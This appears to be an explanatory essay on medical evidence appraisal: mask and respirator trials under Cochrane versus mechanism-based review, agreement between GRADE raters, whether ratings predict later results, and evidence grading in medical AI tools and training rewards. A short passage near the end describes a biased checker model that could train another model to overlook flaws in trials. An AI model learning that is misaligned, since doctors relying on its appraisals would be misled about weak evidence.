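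Scientific American argued that the strong evidence for masks comes from outside trials, and pointed to Kansas. In July 2020 the governor ordered people to wear masks in public, but counties could opt out. COVID rates then fell in the 24 counties with mandates and kept rising in the 81 without, though counties that chose masks may have taken other precautions too. Spira and Tausk (2026), who think that trials have consistently found little or no effect, report the opposite pattern in *On the misuse of time-dependent models in assessing mask usage*. Across 24 European countries, more mask use in 2020 and 2021 went with more excess deaths, perhaps because people wore more masks where the epidemic was worse. A reviewer who includes comparisons like these needs a way to decide which to believe, a problem Cochrane avoided by including neither.

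### Why it matters when people wear a respirator

The clearest test of the two approaches is a narrower question, whether respirators protect health workers better than medical masks do. Ratnayake reanalyses the five trials that Cochrane used to answer it.

Infected people breathe out particles of many sizes. Droplets wider than about 100 microns soon fall to the ground, while smaller ones, called aerosols, can hang in the air and fill a room. An N95 respirator meets an engineering standard for filtration and seals against the face, while a medical mask fits loosely and filters less well. The respirator should therefore have its biggest advantage against aerosols.

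Many hospitals have staff wear medical masks all shift and respirators only for procedures expected to produce aerosols, such as putting a tube down a patient's windpipe. This is sensible if droplets cause most infections the rest of the time. But if patients also produce aerosols by breathing and talking, or infect people before they have symptoms, a worker who wears a respirator only for known risks will not have it on during much of their exposure.

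An example with invented numbers shows how this could hide a benefit. Suppose workers in a mask group have a 10% risk of infection over a winter, with 3 percentage points from patients they know to be ill and 7 from everyone else. Both groups cover their faces only near the known patients. If a respirator halves the risk while worn, the respirator group's risk is 1.5 + 7 = 8.5%. Researchers would need about 5,900 workers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need only about 430 in each group if both groups covered their faces all the time and the risks were 10% and 5%.

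| Trial | Participants | When they wore the masks or respirators | Masks against respirators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loeb 2009 | Nurses in Ontario | Within a metre of a patient with a feverish respiratory illness, and in high-risk procedures | No significant difference |
| MacIntyre 2009 | Adults in Sydney with a sick child at home | In the same room as the child | No significant difference |
| MacIntyre 2011 | Health workers in Beijing | All shift | Less respiratory illness in one of two respirator groups |
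| MacIntyre 2013 | Health workers in Beijing | All shift, or high-risk procedures only for one respirator group | Less respiratory illness with respirators |
| Radonovich 2019 | Health workers at American outpatient clinics | Within 1.83 metres of a patient with known or suspected respiratory illness | No significant difference |

Ratnayake notes that Loeb's and Radonovich's teams both described droplets as the main route of infection, had staff wear respirators only near patients, and found no benefit. MacIntyre's teams did not endorse a single route and allowed for longer wear, and two of their three trials found some benefit. By the fifth day of the Sydney trial, at most 31% of adults in either group were still wearing their masks or respirators properly, and some parents slept unmasked beside their sick child.

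### The Beijing trial and the American one

Ratnayake's main example is the 2013 trial, in which MacIntyre's team assigned 1,669 health workers in 19 Beijing hospitals to one of three policies.

| Outcome | Medical mask all shift | Respirator for high-risk procedures | Respirator all shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical respiratory illness | 17.1% | 11.8% | 7.2% |
| Bacterial colonisation, laboratory-confirmed | 21.0% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
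| Viral respiratory infection, laboratory-confirmed | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Influenza, laboratory-confirmed | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The differences in respiratory illness and bacterial colonisation were statistically significant, but those in viral infections were not. With about 556 workers in each group, 3.3% is 18 people and 2.2% is 12, so chance could easily account for the gap. The trial was far too small to rule out a benefit of that size. To detect a drop from 3.3% to 2.2% reliably, the researchers would have needed about 3,500 workers per group, and even more because they randomised whole groups of staff. Ratnayake thinks the trial was well designed but unlucky in its results for viruses.

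A sceptic will doubt that explanation, because respirators are supposed to stop viruses, yet the clear benefit appeared in an outcome based on symptoms reported by workers who knew what they were wearing. The result for targeted respirators is also puzzling. If dangerous aerosols are present all over the ward, workers who wear a respirator only for certain procedures should do badly, but they reported less illness than those who wore medical masks all shift. That difference may also be due to chance.

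Radonovich's trial covered 137 clinics and four influenza seasons. Laboratory tests confirmed influenza in 7.2% of the mask group and 8.2% of the respirator group, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.45). Ratnayake suggests that the trial found no benefit because nobody wore a respirator continuously. If respirators halved the risk whenever staff wore them, even a ratio of 0.95, the lower end of the interval, would mean that only about a tenth of the mask group's influenza came from situations in which they were wearing masks. In the example above the share was 30%, which would have given a ratio of about 0.84, outside the interval. A tenth is possible, since clinic staff also catch influenza at home and from patients who don't seem ill. In that case, the trial still gives hospitals useful evidence that wearing respirators only near known patients hardly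 helps.

Cochrane's reviewers combined the two respirator groups from Beijing before comparing them with the mask group. If the two groups were equal in size, their rates of 11.8% and 7.2% would average 9.5%. Ratnayake thinks the pooled analysis might have found a significant difference if the reviewers had kept continuous use separate, but didn't test this. Separating the groups would have been better under either approach, because a panel choosing a hospital policy needs to know the result for each. It might well have changed the result for respiratory illness, but probably not for influenza, because the Beijing trial recorded only a handful of influenza cases.

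### Which trial was better?

Cochrane's reviewers scored each trial for risk of bias in six areas, such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and how much data went missing. Radonovich's trial scored low risk in all six, making it the best of the set. The 2013 Beijing trial scored low risk in four areas and unclear risk in the two that concern randomisation.

Ratnayake objects that these scores leave out the most important difference between the trials. MacIntyre's team designed their study to work however the viruses spread, whereas Radonovich's team relied on droplets being the main route. Reviewers use the tool to check whether researchers avoided certain errors, and Ratnayake wants them to also ask whether the design was likely to detect a real effect.

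GRADE can take that question into account, as with the folic acid trial that started too late. A rater could treat the American evidence as indirect if the question is about wearing respirators all shift. Ratnayake answers that raters apply indirectness narrowly, by checking whether the patients, treatments and outcomes match the question. But wearing a respirator all day is a different treatment from wearing one only near certain patients, so even a narrow check should catch this. Raters would still need to know about aerosols to see why the difference matters, and Ratnayake argues that the procedure doesn't require them to find out.

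The scores for blinding are harder to defend. A nurse knows whether she is wearing a respirator, yet the Beijing trial scored low risk. The review's corresponding author told Ratnayake by email that this was because MacIntyre's team had said blinding would not affect the main outcome, which they had confirmed with laboratory tests. Many other trials in the review also used laboratory tests but scored high risk. Laboratory tests also can't correct for changes in behaviour. For example, people who wear a respirator all day may become more careful and avoid crowds after work, which would lower their infections even if the filter had no effect.

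This criticism applies to the Beijing trial, which Ratnayake prefers, as much as to Cochrane. A stricter score for blinding would have made that trial look weaker.

In *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) examined 66 systematic reviews of masks. They found that risk-of-bias tools gave unreliable results when reviewers lacked expertise in the methods or the subject, which happened often. This supports the demand that review teams include people who understand how viruses spread, but it doesn't show that those people would agree with each other.

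### Choosing the mechanism afterwards

GRADE's developers don't let the strength of a mechanism raise or lower a rating because, they say, judgements of how strong a biological rationale is "are easily open to dispute" (quoted by Greenhalgh and colleagues).

The mask trials illustrate the danger of choosing an explanation after the results are known. Ratnayake sorted the five trials by how long people wore respirators, when the results had been public for years. This sorting fits the results, but so would others. The two trials that found a benefit were both run in Beijing hospitals by the same lead researcher, and the benefit was mainly against respiratory illness. The two trials of health workers that found no benefit took place in North America and measured influenza. None of the hospital trials found a significant difference in laboratory-confirmed influenza. So the outcome each team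 measured may explain the pattern at least as well as the hours of wear.

Other details match the mechanism less well. In the 2011 trial, MacIntyre's team checked the fit of respirators for one group and not for another. A good seal should help against aerosols, but 4.6% of the workers with checked respirators had a respiratory illness, compared with 3.3% of those without the check. The difference may be due to chance, but someone who started from the theory that fit doesn't matter could have presented it as confirmation.

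It therefore matters whether researchers committed to a mechanism before seeing the data. MacIntyre's team did so in the trial published in 2013, run in the 2009–2010 flu season, by including a group that wore respirators all shift. The respiratory illness results came out in the order they might have hoped for, apart from the puzzle about targeted use. Ratnayake's other case is similar. Peter Fonagy and colleagues ran a trial of long-term psychoanalytic therapy for depression that had resisted treatment. They expected some of the benefit to appear late, so they followed their 129 patients for two years after therapy ended. The therapy group's depression scores were not significantly better at the end of treatment (16.4 against 17.9, where lower is better) but were clearly better two years later (15.9 against 20.1). A researcher who had extended a failed trial until the results improved would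 deserve much less trust.

### SR+ and the trials that found nothing

In their protocol, Greenhalgh and colleagues planned a method called Systematic Review+ (SR+), which extends EBM+ from appraising a treatment to conducting a systematic review. Reviewers collect a varied sample of trials and observational studies, favouring well-designed and influential ones. They pool results only from studies that are nearly identical, or that they have a mechanistic reason to treat as equivalent. They then examine studies of the mechanism, such as laboratory tests of filters and interviews about why people take masks off, and combine the two kinds of evidence. The team also planned to use Bayesian methods to calculate how confident to be that masks work and how large the effect is.

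The plan is tilted in favour of masks. In the plan, the main role of mechanistic evidence is to explain why masks might be expected to work, and to suggest why they might fail in particular settings. Its starting material comes from a 2024 review by Greenhalgh, MacIntyre and colleagues, *Masks and respirators for prevention of respiratory infections*, which had already come out in favour of masks. Hilda Bastian wrote in *What a New Review Reveals About the Mask Effectiveness Debate*, on PLOS Blogs, that the review had clarified several issues for her, but that the evidence was still not strong enough to end the argument.

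Greenhalgh's team has since reported on masks, in a July 2026 preprint whose title calls the method "mechanism-informed narrative synthesis". The tables in *Supplementary Material for Greenhalgh et al ‘The mask efficacy controversy reconsidered …’* list 37 studies, divided by a line. The team counts only the studies above the line as evidence about whether masks work. It excludes the rest, often because it considers their null result "mechanistically expected".

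Of the 37, 17 are randomised trials by a count of the tables. Eight are above the line, so they count, and nine are below it. None of the nine found a clear benefit. Five of the eight also found no clear benefit in their main analysis, but the team credits them for a favourable secondary result. For example, masks made no significant difference overall in the Sydney household trial, but the adults who wore them consistently for five days had about a sixth of the risk. Those adults chose to do so, so the comparison is no longer randomised, and they may have been more careful in other ways.

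Some of the exclusions are fair. In a trial in Guinea-Bissau, mask wearing differed by only 3% between the villages that received masks and those that didn't, so the trial could hardly have detected an effect. In an Indian trial, about 1% of people caught COVID, although the researchers had planned for 15%. The team also excluded studies that favoured masks, including a Chinese survey in which people without masks had 12 times the risk, a figure based on eight cases. But when a trial finds no effect, people seem to look for a reason it failed, and with mask trials they can nearly always find one. The exclusions would be convincing only if someone who hadn't seen the results decided which trials were capable of finding an effect.

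The largest trial above the line shows that knowledge of behaviour can improve the reading of a result. In Bangladesh, researchers promoted masks in hundreds of villages, and mask wearing rose from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by 9% (confidence interval 0% to 18%). Suppose that a mask cuts only its wearer's risk, by a share e, and that everyone faces the same risk without one. Then

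(1 − 0.42e) / (1 − 0.13e) = 0.91

which gives e ≈ 0.30. A modest effect of promoting masks is therefore compatible with a 30% cut for the people who wear them, though the interval allows anything from nothing to 57%. A health minister deciding whether to promote masks needs the 9%, while a nurse deciding whether to put one on needs the 30%. The two sides often argue as though there were only one number.

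The team is separately treating mask mandates, whose mechanisms are much harder to weigh. The protocol lists visible enforcement as a reason for people to comply, and punitive enforcement as a reason for them to lose trust and stop complying. Mandates may also make people take the disease more seriously, or masks may make them feel safe enough to take other risks. A reviewer could conclude that mandates work or that they don't, depending on which of these mechanisms the reviewer decides has strong support, and EBM+ leaves that decision to expert judgement.

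### How independent are the critics?

Ratnayake, Greenhalgh and Williamson belong to the same project, funded by a British public research programme. The project produced the reanalysis of the respirator trials, the study of 66 reviews, the SR+ protocol and the July preprint. Greenhalgh also wrote the 2024 review with Chughtai and MacIntyre, who led three of the five respirator trials. These connections don't make their arguments wrong, and Bar-Yam's group criticised Cochrane from outside the project. But six papers against the Cochrane review are not six independent opinions.

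The project has also used language models. Ratnayake reports that experts on masks chose the mechanisms they considered most relevant, then built custom GPTs to analyse the trials, particularly how those mechanisms could account for the results. This could save a review team a lot of reading. But it also means that the model starts with a list of approved explanations, and a fluent model will nearly always find one that fits.

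## Do raters agree on GRADE ratings, and do the ratings predict anything?

Cochrane's mask reviewers and Greenhalgh's team followed different methods, so their disagreement is unsurprising. Raters who all follow GRADE should agree much more often, and a developer who rewards correct GRADE ratings depends on this. If two trained raters rate the same evidence differently, the "correct" label partly reflects who wrote it. The ratings should also predict which findings will hold up. If later trials overturned high-rated evidence as often as low-rated evidence, a model would gain little by learning to tell them apart.

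### Agreement beyond chance

Kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected for the agreement they would reach by guessing. Suppose two raters sort the same 100 bodies of evidence into "higher" (high or moderate certainty) and "lower" (low or very low).

| | Rater B: higher | Rater B: lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: higher | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater A: lower | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

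They agree on 70 of the 100. If each had handed out the same number of ratings at random, they would have agreed on "higher" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and on "lower" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, or 50% altogether. Kappa is the agreement they reached beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have reached:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. For scales with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between high and moderate as smaller than one between high and very low.

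### People rating the same evidence

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 15 members of the GRADE working group and 10 students of health research methods to each rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, the participants rated the evidence first by overall impression and then by GRADE. The researchers measured inter-rater reliability, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the evidence and not from the person rating it.

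Reliability for two raters going by overall impression was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the GRADE members. It rose to 0.66 and 0.72 when they used GRADE. The members' impressions were no more consistent than the students', so the improvement seems to come from the procedure rather than expertise. Reliability did not improve when randomly paired raters discussed the evidence and agreed on a joint rating.

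The figures for two raters appear to describe the average of their ratings, because reliability climbs to 0.74–0.80 with three raters and 0.79–0.84 with four, just as it should for averages. If so, a standard formula gives the reliability of one person working alone:

R₁ = R₂ / (2 − R₂)

This comes to about 0.49 for a student and 0.56 for a GRADE member. A developer who pays for one expert label per question would therefore get labels in which nearly half the variation is unrelated to the evidence, and no model could learn to predict that part by reading the studies.

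The GRADE working group ran this test on its own system, and other teams have found less agreement. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had two reviewers independently apply GRADE to three systematic reviews. An earlier report of the work, *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, gives a kappa of 0.44 for the overall rating across 51 outcomes in the first review. The kappa was 0.84 for inconsistency and 0.41 for risk of bias, but only 0.18 for imprecision. One reviewer saw no indirectness anywhere, and the other agreed in only 41% of cases.

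Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, split GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating into 30 smaller questions. Two reviewers from a pool of seven answered the questions for each of 29 meta-analyses. Six of the seven had no formal training or experience in GRADE. The reviewers agreed perfectly on whether the confidence interval included both benefit and harm, and on how large the trials were. They agreed much less on whether the trials had reported their outcomes selectively (kappa 0.25).

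Imprecision, which had caused Hartling's reviewers trouble, thus became one of the easiest parts of GRADE, probably because the question was different. Raters can simply read off a confidence interval, but Hartling's reviewers had to decide whether the imprecision was bad enough to lower the rating. Mercuri and colleagues complain that GRADE does not clearly distinguish a "serious" limitation from a "very serious" one. Labels are therefore likely to be more repeatable when a rubric line requires people to report a fact than when it requires them to judge whether the rater took off the right number of levels.

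Meader's reviewers agreed least on indirectness. Kappa was below zero both for whether the patients in the trials matched those in the question and for whether the treatments did. This weakens one defence of GRADE against EBM+, because raters are supposed to use indirectness to catch problems such as folic acid given too late or respirators worn for only part of a shift, and they may not apply it consistently.

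Two reviewers can agree often and still have a kappa below zero if nearly all their answers are the same. For example, two reviewers might both judge the patients a good match in 27 of 29 meta-analyses, and each object to a different one of the other two. They would agree 93.1% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance would be 93.3%, so kappa would be −0.04. Meader and colleagues instead attribute the low kappa to the amount of judgement that indirectness requires.

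### Does highly rated evidence hold up?

Researchers can't look up a treatment's true effect, so they test GRADE ratings by checking whether an estimate stays much the same as new trials come in. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, began with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight randomised trials. They cut each one off at earlier points, such as after the first four trials, to get 160 smaller sets.

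Thirteen professional reviewers rated these sets in pairs, without knowing what the later trials had found. They used a US government agency's version of GRADE, which calls the lowest level "insufficient". Their reliability was 0.56, about the same as that reported above for a GRADE member rating alone. An estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed.

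In a survey, 208 experts had said that at least 86% of high-rated estimates should remain stable. Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% or 76% did, depending on how they defined stability. But only 17 sets had a high rating, so 12 or 13 estimates were stable where the experts would have expected 15, and chance could easily explain the difference. Estimates with moderate ratings remained stable about as often as expected.

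The results for the lowest-rated estimates were more surprising. The experts expected no more than a third to remain stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. Gartlehner and colleagues conclude that many low and insufficient ratings seem too strict. Some of the team belonged to the GRADE working group or had helped write the guidance they were testing, so they had little reason to look for this result.

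They also used the C-index to measure how well the ratings separated stable estimates from unstable ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen stable estimate has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system would score 1. The GRADE ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

That is a poor result, though a C-index of 1 is the wrong standard for a scale with four levels and many ties. Suppose that 86% of the high-rated estimates had been stable, 71% of the moderate, 60% of the low and 33% of the insufficient, which are the figures within the experts' expected ranges that come closest to what happened. With the same numbers of sets at each level, the C-index would still have been only about 0.66. So the ratings improved on chance by somewhat less than half as much as the experts' expectations would imply.

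The design also makes weak evidence look more stable than it is. Every set came from a body of evidence that eventually received a high rating. If later trials had contradicted the early ones, reviewers might have rated the whole body down for inconsistency, and the study would have left it out. The final estimate also includes the early trials, which brings the early and final estimates closer together.

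### Why ratings can change when effects don't

In *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) avoided the first of these problems by comparing Cochrane reviews with their updates, whatever the original rating. In 207 pairs, the odds that low or very low evidence moved up to moderate or high were 2.1 times the odds that better-rated evidence moved down (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 4.12). Of the 39 reviews that began at very low, 9 rose to moderate or high. No review fell from moderate or high to very low.

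A changed rating doesn't necessarily mean a changed clinical conclusion, and the direction of the effect reversed in only six reviews. Djulbegovic and colleagues also compared effect sizes before and after the update. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.02 both in the 33 reviews whose rating rose and in the 16 whose rating fell. They found this troubling and called for better methods of appraisal, though they still defend the principle that some evidence deserves more trust than other evidence.

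Both results can be true because a rating describes how uncertain an estimate is, and an uncertain estimate can turn out to be right. If new trials with 16 times as many patients had found the same reduction as the small zelvarin trial, the confidence interval would have shrunk to between a 7% and a 25% cut in admissions, and would no longer have included a rise. A GRADE rater could then have raised the rating from low to high, although the estimate had not changed. The reviews whose ratings rose seem to fit this pattern, since their standard errors were typically about 1.46 times as large before the update as after it.

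As with the observational studies, the average can be near 1 even when individual estimates change a lot, because increases and decreases can cancel out. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore also measured how far estimates moved in either direction. The median change was 1.12-fold in reviews whose rating rose and 1.21-fold in those whose rating fell, again with no clear difference. But the rating fell in only 16 reviews, and the interval around their average ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so the study could have missed a large difference. The original reviews contained 1,814 trials and the updates 2,403. If the reviewers kept the old trials, these made up about three quarters of the trials in the updates, so most estimates had little room to move.

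A better test is to sort reviews by their original rating and see what happens to each group. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, did this for 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials.

| Original rating | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update | 
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
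| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High ratings did predict more stable estimates, which typically changed by a factor of only 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 at the other levels. Among those other levels, stability did not follow the order of the ratings, and estimates rated very low were as stable as those rated moderate. A reward that gives more credit for "low" than for "moderate" when the label is "very low" would train the model on distinctions that predicted nothing in these reviews.

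The way the researchers measured stability may partly explain this. An imprecise estimate that is not statistically significant counts as stable if it is still not significant after the update, even though it was almost useless to doctors both times. Stability was more consistently related to the number of GRADE concerns about the evidence than to the final rating. Direction and significance stayed the same in 93% of reviews with no concerns, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

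These studies don't test GRADE's most disputed rule, which starts observational studies at a lower level. Gartlehner's sets and the 150 reviews contained only randomised trials. The 2022 study included a few reviews with observational evidence, and leaving them out made no significant difference. The case for the rule still rests on direct comparisons of observational studies with randomised trials, such as those by Toews and colleagues.

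### Language models as raters

An AI developer who rewards GRADE ratings will probably also want a language model to check them. Developers of Core GRADE, writing for the EBHC Conference, say that language models could speed up the technical parts of the work but cannot yet replace the deliberation it needs. Several studies from 2025 test language models on one of those parts, judging a trial's risk of bias with RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials.

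*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) compares the models' judgements with human judgements, both those published in Cochrane reviews and those of other reviewers. RoB 2 has two versions of the questions about departures from the planned treatment, one for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and one for the effect of following it.

| Possible source of bias | Same judgement as Cochrane | Same judgement as the other reviewers |
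|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 75% | 85% |
| Departures from treatment (effect of assignment) | 57.5% | 65% |
| Departures from treatment (effect of following it) | 50% | 55% |
| Missing data | 70% | 83.8% |
| Measuring the outcome | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Choosing which results to report | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Overall (effect of assignment) | 57.5% | 65% |
| Overall (effect of following it) | 70% | 70% |

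The study reports these percentages as accuracy, but they depend on who set the standard. On the choice of results to report, the models matched the other reviewers 93.8% of the time and Cochrane 73.8%. If both figures cover the same trials, the other reviewers and Cochrane must have disagreed in at least a fifth of cases.

ChatGPT-4o also did best on randomisation. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, found that it was about as consistent with human reviewers there as they are with one another. Its overall judgements matched theirs more often than some human reviewers match each other, but less often than the most consistent reviewers, who reportedly match about 80% of the time. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (2025) found only slight to fair agreement with Cochrane reviewers in every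 area with its main prompt. Other prompts raised agreement to moderate for randomisation and for measuring the outcome. Claude and the Cochrane reviewers often differed over how much a lack of blinding or some missing data mattered. Blinding had also been a problem in Cochrane's mask review.

Claude 2 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The figures may still show which parts of the method depend most on judgement.

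The direction of a checker's errors matters as well as their number. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, found that their custom model judged slightly more studies to be at low risk of bias than human researchers did. If a model with that bias were used as a checker in training another model, it would tend to reward answers that overlook flaws in trials, and the model being trained could learn to overlook them too.

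Models can also give fairly consistent answers when they repeat an assessment. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* (2025), researchers had one model assess the methods of the same systematic reviews 60 times, and its answers to 18 of the 27 questions never varied. Consistency is useful in a checker, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct.

If a newer model matched Cochrane's reviewers every time, that would show it had learned to apply the method as they do, but not that the method works. Two raters who graded drugs by the first letter of their names would have a kappa of 1. Even if a model reproduced every rating in the 150 updated reviews, the evidence it rated very low would have held up as often as the evidence it rated moderate. To test a model's ratings, a developer has to compare them with what later trials found, or ask the model to forecast those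 findings directly.

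## Which evidence rules are already built into medical AI?

Developers have built evidence rules into medical AI in two ways. Some systems show a grade next to the answer, and the doctor decides how to use it. The best-known of these grades is related to GRADE. Other developers reward a model during training for handling evidence in a certain way. The rule then affects every answer the model gives, and the doctor never sees it. Most of the training schemes described below reward agreement with a source, an answer key or a group of doctors, and don't rank study types.

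### A letter beside the answer

OpenEvidence is an American company whose search engine answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In July 2026 it added EvidenceGrade, which grades the evidence behind an answer from A to D. In its launch statement, OpenEvidence (2026) describes the feature as a "starting point" that builds on GRADE and that doctors will help to improve.

Many doctors will see these letters. In July, 915,000 verified American clinicians were using OpenEvidence, more than 690,000 of them physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports more than 42 million questions in September. The company also claims to reach 65% of American doctors, but Exame notes that this figure is not an independent measurement.

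The system first decides whether a question can be graded, and leaves out requests for definitions or summaries. It then scores each retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the model is trained to weigh study design, consistency, precision and how directly the evidence applies. GRADE ratings use the same factors.

| Grade | Evidence that earns it |
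|---|---|
| A | Randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines that make strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples, surrogate outcomes, or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews and expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
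| D | Case reports, case series, laboratory and animal data, or extrapolation from mechanisms |
| U | The system cannot assign a grade |

Observational evidence about a treatment can earn a B, one step below the top, whereas GRADE traditionally starts it two levels below the top. Comparisons with randomised trials support roughly a B for a careful trial emulation that compares new users of two similar drugs. A B would be too high for the old hormone studies, which would get a C only if the system detected their other flaws.

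Under these definitions, the laboratory finding about zelvarin would get a D. The gene-editing treatment of the baby in Philadelphia would also get a D, because the evidence is one case and a well-understood mechanism. Evidence from surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcome patients care about, gets a higher grade. Before CAST, a trial showing that a drug suppressed extra heartbeats would have fit grade B, although the drugs turned out to kill people. A careful grader could have given a lower grade, but the published definitions don't require it.

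### How consensus gets into grade A

Grade A includes both randomised trials and guidelines with strong recommendations. But a guideline is a panel's judgement about evidence, and GRADE sometimes allows a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence.

The small trial, health records and laboratory work on Zelvarin would together earn a B or a C. If the guideline panel then strongly recommended the drug, the same evidence could qualify for an A without data from any new patients. A doctor who saw the A might reasonably assume that somebody had run a better trial.

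How often this happens depends on how the letters are assigned, and reports differ. Fierce Healthcare describes the letter as a grade for the evidence behind an answer, while TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes a separate letter for each paper. With separate letters, a doctor could at least see that the A belonged to a guideline and the C to a trial.

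The supply of guidelines is also growing. ACP and OpenEvidence (2026) announced in November that OpenEvidence would license guidance from the American College of Physicians (ACP), the largest medical specialty organisation in the United States. This gives doctors easier access to careful work, but it also adds recommendations that could raise a grade.

OpenEvidence's launch statement contains no training data or validation results, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports any. It remains unclear who labelled the examples the grading model learned from and how often its letter grades match the ratings of trained GRADE raters. Human raters working alone agree only moderately with each other, so a validation study would need several raters for each question.

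Researchers have tested OpenEvidence's answers, but not whether a B is more reliable than a C. A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared OpenEvidence and a rival medical product with three general-purpose models. Exame reports that the general models did better on all three parts of the test, which included 100 real questions from doctors. OpenEvidence disputed the benchmarks and alleged a conflict of interest. According to TechTarget, a later preprint favoured OpenEvidence, but the news site STAT found that the company had supplied the data and paid the survey respondents without disclosing its role.

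### Grading the evidence or the answer

OpenEvidence argues that an answer is as trustworthy as the evidence behind it. In a second statement that month, it called open grading of evidence "the standard clinical AI must meet". But a model can misreport an excellent trial, so good evidence does not guarantee a trustworthy answer.

Trip Database, a British medical search engine, planned two scores for its AskTrip service, each from 1 to 3. One rates the strength of the evidence and the other rates the quality of the answer, including whether it uses the evidence faithfully and sounds suitably confident. Unlike a single letter grade, two scores can show that a good answer rests on weak evidence. In Trip's example, the question is whether an ointment with 10% salicylic acid is the same as petroleum jelly. Hardly any direct evidence exists, so the evidence scores 1. The answer scores 3 because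 it explains the chemical difference and states that studies are lacking.

The GRADE working group is developing its own tool, GRADErater. In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe a first version that applies decision rules drawn from official GRADE guidance, under human oversight. They are still evaluating the rules and will seek the group's formal approval later. One of their principles is that the tool should comply with current guidance, so its ratings should change when the guidance does. A developer who wanted to reward a model for its GRADE ratings might well use such a tool to check them. But that would remove the human overseer, and GRADE's developers expect the overseer's overall impression to correct the arithmetic behind a rating.

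Harvard's Library of Evidence, a collection of rules for hospital software, bases its grades on Oxford's 2011 levels of evidence, according to its *About* page. Two curators and a clinician must agree on each grade. Because other products use different hierarchies, the same study could receive different grades in different products. A doctor who used two of them would at least learn that the grade depends on the method.

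### Training on an appraisal method

The clearest case of rewarding a method of appraisal is *Beyond Outcome Verification*, which turns the rules for assessing risk of bias into a program that checks a model's reasoning step by step. Under such rules, the answers to simple questions determine the verdict. If the model notes that doctors could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, a verdict of low risk contradicts that answer, and the program can mark it wrong without input from a person or another model.

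The method raised F1, an accuracy score that balances false alarms against misses, by up to 20% over the best existing models. It also did 6.5% better than rewarding only the final verdict. Training this way makes a model better at applying the rules, but the model would presumably share their gaps. If the rules don't require checking whether staff wore respirators during most of their exposure, training would not reward the model for checking it.

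### How FaithMed works

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to rewarding evidence-based medicine as a whole. The team trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each can search a library several times before answering a medical exam question. A separate model then judges each step of the reasoning against yes-or-no criteria, grouped under five headings from the teaching of evidence-based medicine.

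| Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Ask | A precise clinical question, and the patient's decisive features |
| Acquire | Searches aimed at a specific gap in what the model knows |
| Appraise | Accurate use of cited passages, attention to conflicts between them, and an admission when they don't answer the question |
| Apply | Evidence that fits the patient, reasons for rejecting other options, and a preference for direct or authoritative sources |
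| Assess | Uncertainty, second thoughts about an early guess, and tradeoffs such as benefit against harm |

The training signal for each step, called its advantage, combines two comparisons:

A = A_outcome + 0.05 × A_process

A_outcome compares the correctness of the whole attempt's answer with that of the model's other attempts at the same question. A_process compares the number of criteria this step met with the number met by comparable steps. Both are in standard deviations.

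Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and four are right. The right ones get an A_outcome of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A step two standard deviations better than its rivals on the criteria gains 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. So a step that good scores −0.90 in a wrong attempt, while an equally poor step scores +0.90 in a right one. The exam's answer key outweighs the criteria unless all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, in which case A_outcome is zero and the criteria decide the result.

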